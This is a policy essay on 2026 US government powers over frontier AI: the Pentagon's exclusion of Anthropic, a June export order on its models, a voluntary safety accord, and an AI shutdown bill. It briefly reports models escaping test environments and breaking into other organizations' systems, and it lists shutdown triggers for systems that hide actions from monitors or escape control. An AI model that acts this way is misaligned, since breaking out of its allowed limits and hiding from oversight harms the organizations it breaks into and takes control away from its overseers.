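Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to relax these terms, and the company refused. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

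One legal basis was a 2018 law that Congress passed amid concern about Chinese and Russian technology in government systems. The law lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier when necessary to protect national security, if no milder measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally has a chance to respond first, but the agency can postpone that step in urgent cases, as the Pentagon did.

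The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred using Claude in a military operation already under way abroad. The majority accepted that this history left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.

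The Pentagon has a good reason not to depend on software whose maker may object to a mission, but it could have dealt with that by buying from another company. The exclusion also stops the Pentagon's contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The 2018 law defines supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage, malicious functions and other manipulation. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens this definition and leaves contractors uncertain about what it covers. This resembles the pattern Gross describes, in which officials take a power meant for one danger and apply it to another.

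A federal court in California was less deferential, ruling in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

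Anthropic's exclusion was still in force in mid-November, eight months after it began. A month earlier, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, had ruled out the company's return, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

### The June 2026 export order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic considers Mythos better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

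Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

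Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that customers' automated work stopped partway through. Companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, so a measure meant to protect American security sent some business to China.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models already on the market could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

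The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organizations, while Fable stayed under the full restriction. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time". On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

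By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the behavior in Amazon's report, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
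- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these commitments has an end date. Not all of them were concessions, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and wanted common rules for the industry, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have offered without the order.

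### Doubts about the order's legality

The Commerce Department can require a license for a particular export by sending the company a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they don't have to approve such letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

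The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is unclear whether these rules cover the use of an AI model over the internet. When a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued, arguing that the order exceeded any authority Congress had granted.

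The government lifted the order a week later. As with the cryptography controls, it backed down before a court could decide whether an export rule that also restricted Americans at home was lawful.

Members of both parties questioned Kessler about the bureau's methods. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more security.

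### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final version made the process voluntary:

1. The National Security Agency develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
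2. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The president's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in one of its sections authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick could therefore require a license under export law ten days later without violating the order.

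The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations asked Trump on September 9 to release it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still secret on October 13, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

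Critics say the result is effectively a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, relies mainly on OpenAI's case. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Congress had passed no law requiring this approval.

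OpenAI cooperated but objected to the arrangement. It said in a statement quoted by RANE, a risk analysis company, that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Gross warned that people come to accept exceptional measures as normal, and OpenAI evidently saw the same danger here.

The critics' evidence has limits. OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks, and the company may have had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model. OpenAI and Anthropic were also asking the administration to turn the review process into formal rules, and they disliked unpredictable decisions more than government review.

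### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments and in some cases broke into other organizations' computer systems. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

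On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks. The companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team verify that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee it all. The accord leaves open whether Congress should turn these measures into law.

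The companies have no legal duty to comply with the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies agreed to a schedule at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

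In October Trump also announced a task force to manage these measures, called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted a charter by October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold 2026).

Higgs's point about ideology helps explain why the government's response has been mild. In 2026 there was an alarming series of incidents and the public was worried, but the president disliked regulation and chose voluntary pledges. A later government that believes in tighter control can build on the existing accord, task force and testing program.

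### The administration's case

The administration argues that the most capable models create new security risks and that it has dealt with them without burdening the industry. Its executive order says it does not impose licensing, and the accord adds no regulations. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the June order as a brief measure to keep infrastructure safe.

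The security argument is sound but limited. Anthropic itself says that Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a proper legal process. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. There is less agreement about whether the weakness Amazon reported was serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown, and the government has not published its assessment.

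The claim that the system is voluntary is weaker. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. In October Michael, who also sits on the new task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that refuse to cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. If the report is right, the one company known to have refused such a request received an export order.

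### Whether the June power receded

Judged by actual use, the June order is among the emergency measures that receded fastest. The government dropped the entire license requirement after 18 days without a court forcing it to. If officials had wanted permanent control over the company, they could have kept approving customers one list at a time, as they did with Mythos for four days.

Restraint may not be the main reason the June order ended so soon. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. Foreign competition had undermined the cryptography controls in much the same way. The harm from the June order was also immediately visible to a large company and its customers, unlike the harm from a secret patent. On this reading, the government might keep restricting a model for much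 longer if it had no equivalent.

By the other measures, the emergency powers have receded little. The legal authority for the order is as broad as it was on June 12, and companies now know how the government might use it. Anthropic's commitments and the testing program have outlasted the order, and the task force is new. Kessler's bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, although that money would pay for all kinds of export enforcement.

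The leverage the order created appears to have outlasted it. This is the better-supported reading, though it rests on about six months of evidence and a few officials' remarks. It would be much weaker if a company declined the voluntary review, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no penalty.

Several of the order's critics want Congress to replace this leverage with a statute. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers written for the purpose. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Either law would give companies protections they lacked in June. But a law that improves safeguards can also let a power continue indefinitely, as terrorism laws did in Britain and France.

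## Whether an AI rivalry has an end point

The June 2026 export order ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a filter. The rivalry with China is a much broader reason for security measures, and its end is harder to define. Anyone who promises that AI-race measures will be temporary needs to explain when they would stop.

### The case that the measures would be temporary

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives one of the most detailed accounts. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will lead the effort to build superintelligence, AI systems much smarter than humans. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily. Their core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. By December 2026 no such merger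 had happened.

Aschenbrenner expects companies to return to civilian work "once the initial peril has passed, and the world has stabilized". He points out that private nuclear power grew out of a government weapons program, and that Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also trusts American courts, laws and military norms to restrain the government in the meantime, because they have done so for centuries.

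His case is stronger when combined with *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he argues that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. A democracy that tightens security, by contrast, can loosen it again after an election. On this view, a temporary loss of openness is reasonable if it prevents a permanent loss of freedom. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him as saying that the race will decide "whether liberal democracy survives".

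But Aschenbrenner promises only a partial return to normal. Companies would get their civilian markets back, while the government would keep the military uses and continue to enforce safety rules. His nuclear example fits this description. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, eight years after it created Restricted Data, and the secrecy law is still in force.

### The objection

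The argument that AI-race measures would not be temporary has four premises:

1. Wartime powers ended when a surrender, a treaty or a date in the law ended the war.
2. A technological rivalry has no such event.
3. Without one, nobody is obliged to declare the threat over, and the officials who hold the powers have little reason to volunteer.
4. Powers that nobody is obliged to end usually remain.

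It follows that AI-race measures would probably become permanent, even if the people who introduced them sincerely meant to give them up.

Wartime powers do not always end when the war does. Britain rationed food for nine years after Germany surrendered, and the United States closed its War Industries Board more than two years before it was legally at peace. A surrender did not end these powers by itself, but it gave soldiers, businesses and voters a good argument for ending them and made it hard for officials to say that the danger remained. Opponents of emergency powers might never have that argument in an AI race.

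### Five possible end points

| Possible end point | Who could certify it | Would it remove the reason for the measures? |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive American lead | Intelligence agencies, largely from secret evidence | No, since the leader has the most to protect |
| A verified agreement with China | Inspectors | Partly, but inspections would continue |
| Defenses that remove the danger | Testers, for one danger at a time | Only until a more capable model appears |
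| Spread of the technology | Anyone who can test the available models | Yes for controls on existing models, but not for surveillance of users |
| A political decision | The president or Congress | It would not have to |

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improves fast enough. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a think tank report, puts Chinese AI about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Aschenbrenner could reply that today's lead doesn't count because nobody has superintelligence yet.

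The atomic bomb is a better test, because the United States was the only country that had one when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The country's decisive lead gave it a secret worth keeping, and Congress made the secrecy permanent. Aschenbrenner also wants the winner to stop other countries from building dangerous AI, which it would have to keep doing for as long as they could try.

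He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would fear that the other was secretly racing ahead. Recent events partly support him. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering and that Trump had shown no interest. Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access to their models, logs and internal messages. But Singer says the science of checking such promises is still at an early stage. He also thinks China may change its position if its own companies see evidence of catastrophic risks.

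A working international agreement would remove much of the reason to race, but inspectors would have to keep monitoring the AI laboratories. Congress has tied a restriction to such an agreement before, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred exchanges of atomic information with other countries until enforceable international safeguards existed. The nuclear-armed states never agreed on such safeguards for their own arsenals, and Congress loosened the ban anyway in 1954.

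Better defenses could allow some measures to end sooner. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. If defenders repaired the most important systems, the government would have less reason to restrict a model that finds software flaws. Testers could check the repairs by attacking those systems. However, a more capable model might find flaws that earlier ones had missed, and repairing software doesn't stop biological weapons. This end point therefore works for a measure aimed at one specific danger, but not for one that cites the risks of frontier AI in general.

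Controls also lose their purpose once foreigners can get an equally good product elsewhere, as happened with cryptography. IAPS considers it only a matter of time before American adversaries have models as capable as Mythos. But officials could drop the controls on old models and apply them to new ones. The spread of the technology might even increase demand for surveillance, because the government can watch a few companies while only they have the dangerous models, but may want to watch everyone once anyone can run such a model at home.

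AI-race measures could end for ordinary political reasons, whatever happens with China or the technology, although the objection is right that no event would oblige anyone to end them. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty for AI developers while the race was going on, and Congress let Section 702 lapse without thinking that foreign threats had ended. An executive order, which the next president can cancel, is more likely to end this way than a permanent law.

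### What the Cold War suggests

Defenders of AI-race measures can point out that the Cold War had no scheduled end either, yet the American military shrank by more than a third after it ended. Congress also repealed the emergency detention law in 1971 and let the draft end in 1973, while the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued.

This is a good argument that powers can recede during a rivalry, but it is less reassuring about what happens afterward. Nuclear weapons outlasted the Soviet Union, and so did the laws that keep their designs secret. AI-race measures also have two justifications, the rival state and the technology itself. If the Chinese government fell, an AI model that could break into hospital computers would be just as dangerous. Measures aimed at China might then recede, as troop numbers did in the 1990s, while measures aimed at the models stayed in place.

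### Dudziak and Posner on wartime

The legal historian Mary Dudziak gives another reason to distrust promises that a measure will be temporary. "Built into the concept of wartime is the assumption of an inevitable endpoint," she writes in *War Time*, as quoted in Posner's review of the book, *The Longest Battle*. Because people expect a war to end, they accept sacrifices they would otherwise refuse. Presidents know this, so they describe a threat as a war to gain support and expand their powers. But one conflict follows another, and Americans end up living with the restrictions permanently. To show how rarely the country has been at peace, Dudziak charts the periods for which the military has awarded combat medals. These periods cover almost all the years since World War II.

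If Dudziak is right, a promise that AI-race measures will be temporary is dangerous in itself, because it persuades people to accept them.

Posner replies that the only good reason to limit a freedom is to make people safer, so the length of a threat has little to do with whether a measure is justified. A short war against a weak enemy, such as the American invasion of Panama, might justify no limits, while a permanent danger might justify permanent ones. He thinks travelers accept airport checkpoints because the checkpoints make them safer, not because they expect the checkpoints to end.

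He also finds her evidence weak. Two long entries, Berlin from 1945 to 1990 and Korea from 1954 onward, fill most of the medal chart, and he doesn't think the United States was continuously at war in either place. He says she also doesn't show that Americans gave up freedoms because they expected a war to be short. They may instead have been afraid of a real threat.

Posner's criticism of the evidence is convincing, but he too quickly dismisses how long a measure lasts, which affects how heavy a burden it is. An AI researcher might agree to one year of constant monitoring but refuse twenty, and a voter might reasonably make the same distinction about surveillance.

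His argument also doesn't support the claim that AI-race measures will be temporary. He thinks modern technology has put destructive weapons within reach of ordinary individuals, a problem that may never go away, so Americans may have to learn to live with intrusive surveillance. Applied to AI, his reasoning supports telling the public that some powers may be permanent and designing those powers accordingly.

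### Whether AI makes powers harder to reverse

Governments have given up some powers because the people they relied on stopped cooperating. American soldiers demonstrated in 1946 when the army slowed their return home. In 1920 a Labor Department official canceled most of the deportation warrants he reviewed. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records became public because a contractor leaked a court order. If AI systems did more of the watching and policing, governments would need fewer people who might object or talk to the press.

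Aschenbrenner makes this argument about dictators. AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent, and robotic soldiers and police could be "programmed to be perfectly obedient", which would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. He thinks the danger extends beyond dictators, because it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use the power to crush opposition.

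This weakens his case for a temporary government project. He counts on American generals to refuse illegal orders as one safeguard, but a president who commanded obedient machines directly would not need their consent. The technology that could make a dictatorship permanent could therefore also make a democracy's emergency powers harder to reverse.

Aschenbrenner also gives a reason to doubt that AI would change so much. He points out that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that centuries-old institutions prevent it. Posner notes that civil liberties in the United States have expanded over the long run, and they did so while the government was acquiring wiretaps, computers and spy satellites. Votes, lawsuits or business lobbying ended many of the powers that did end, and none of these depends on anyone disobeying an order.

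The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is early evidence for both sides. Claude's built-in restrictions show that relying on AI doesn't guarantee obedience, but the Pentagon can look for a supplier that sets fewer conditions.

AI could also remove cost as a reason to end emergency powers. Cost counted against Britain's wartime identity card, but such a scheme would be harder to close on those grounds if software ran most of it.

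All this makes AI a bigger obstacle to ending surveillance and coercion than to ending export controls or production orders, since companies bear the costs of those measures and can lobby against them. The most extreme version of the argument depends on robot armies and robot police, which no democracy has.

### Exit rules in the shutdown bill

After the June order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A bill introduced on July 23 would provide part of such a framework. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

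The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown or a milder step after any of these events:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
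- The system hides a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
- The system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers are a clear improvement on the June order, which gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. None of them mentions competition with another country, so the race with China alone would not justify a shutdown. But the definition of escaping control is broad enough to include minor misbehavior. The bill also excludes events during structured testing, so it might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face that month, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal evaluation.

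The bill contains several kinds of review but no expiry date.

| Safeguard | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. |
| Courts | The company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. |
| Congress | The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote. |
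| Yearly update | The secretary redefines which companies and AI systems the law covers. |
| Expiry | None, either for an order or for the power itself. |

An order could therefore outlast the problem that caused it. The department would have to check that the company had obeyed, but the bill does not require it to check later whether the danger had passed. The yearly update is also a weak safeguard, because the secretary could use it to extend the law to more companies. The information companies hand over would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might find it hard to judge whether a shutdown was still necessary.

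A reasonable argument against automatic expiry is that an AI system that hides from its monitors doesn't become safe just because 90 days have passed. But Congress could let the secretary renew an order on new evidence that the danger remained, and set a separate end date for the power itself.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who should be able to order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Voters who are this worried may care more about whether the government can act than about how its powers end.

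In November, California and members of Congress made more proposals for emergency powers over AI. None had become law by November 23, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which criticizes them for leaving the triggers undefined.

### Federal responsibility for AI companies' security

Other proposals would give the government a larger role in protecting AI companies from spies and saboteurs. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argues that companies can't defend themselves against a determined state. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) recommends that Washington treat the security of frontier AI laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

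This reasoning rests on how valuable the laboratories are, so it provides no obvious trigger or expiry date. Their value to spies won't disappear when a particular crisis ends, and winning the race would increase it. If Congress wanted such an arrangement to be temporary, it would have to choose a date for reviewing or ending it.

IAPS proposes a milder, voluntary version in which the NSA would help AI developers detect threats. On paper, a company could leave when it no longer wanted the help. But the government has threatened to use export controls against uncooperative companies, so a company that left might face consequences.

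Rasser wants his proposed security agency to apply the same process to every developer and choose remedies in proportion to the problem. The agency would have safeguards against capture by the industry it reviews. The proposal might prevent another worldwide shutdown over a single weakness, but the agency would be permanent. The administration's framework was still secret when Conner wrote about it in October, so the public could not check whether it had exit rules.

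Congress has a recent model for putting an end date on AI legislation. A bipartisan bill from June 2026 would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years, according to ArcaMax.
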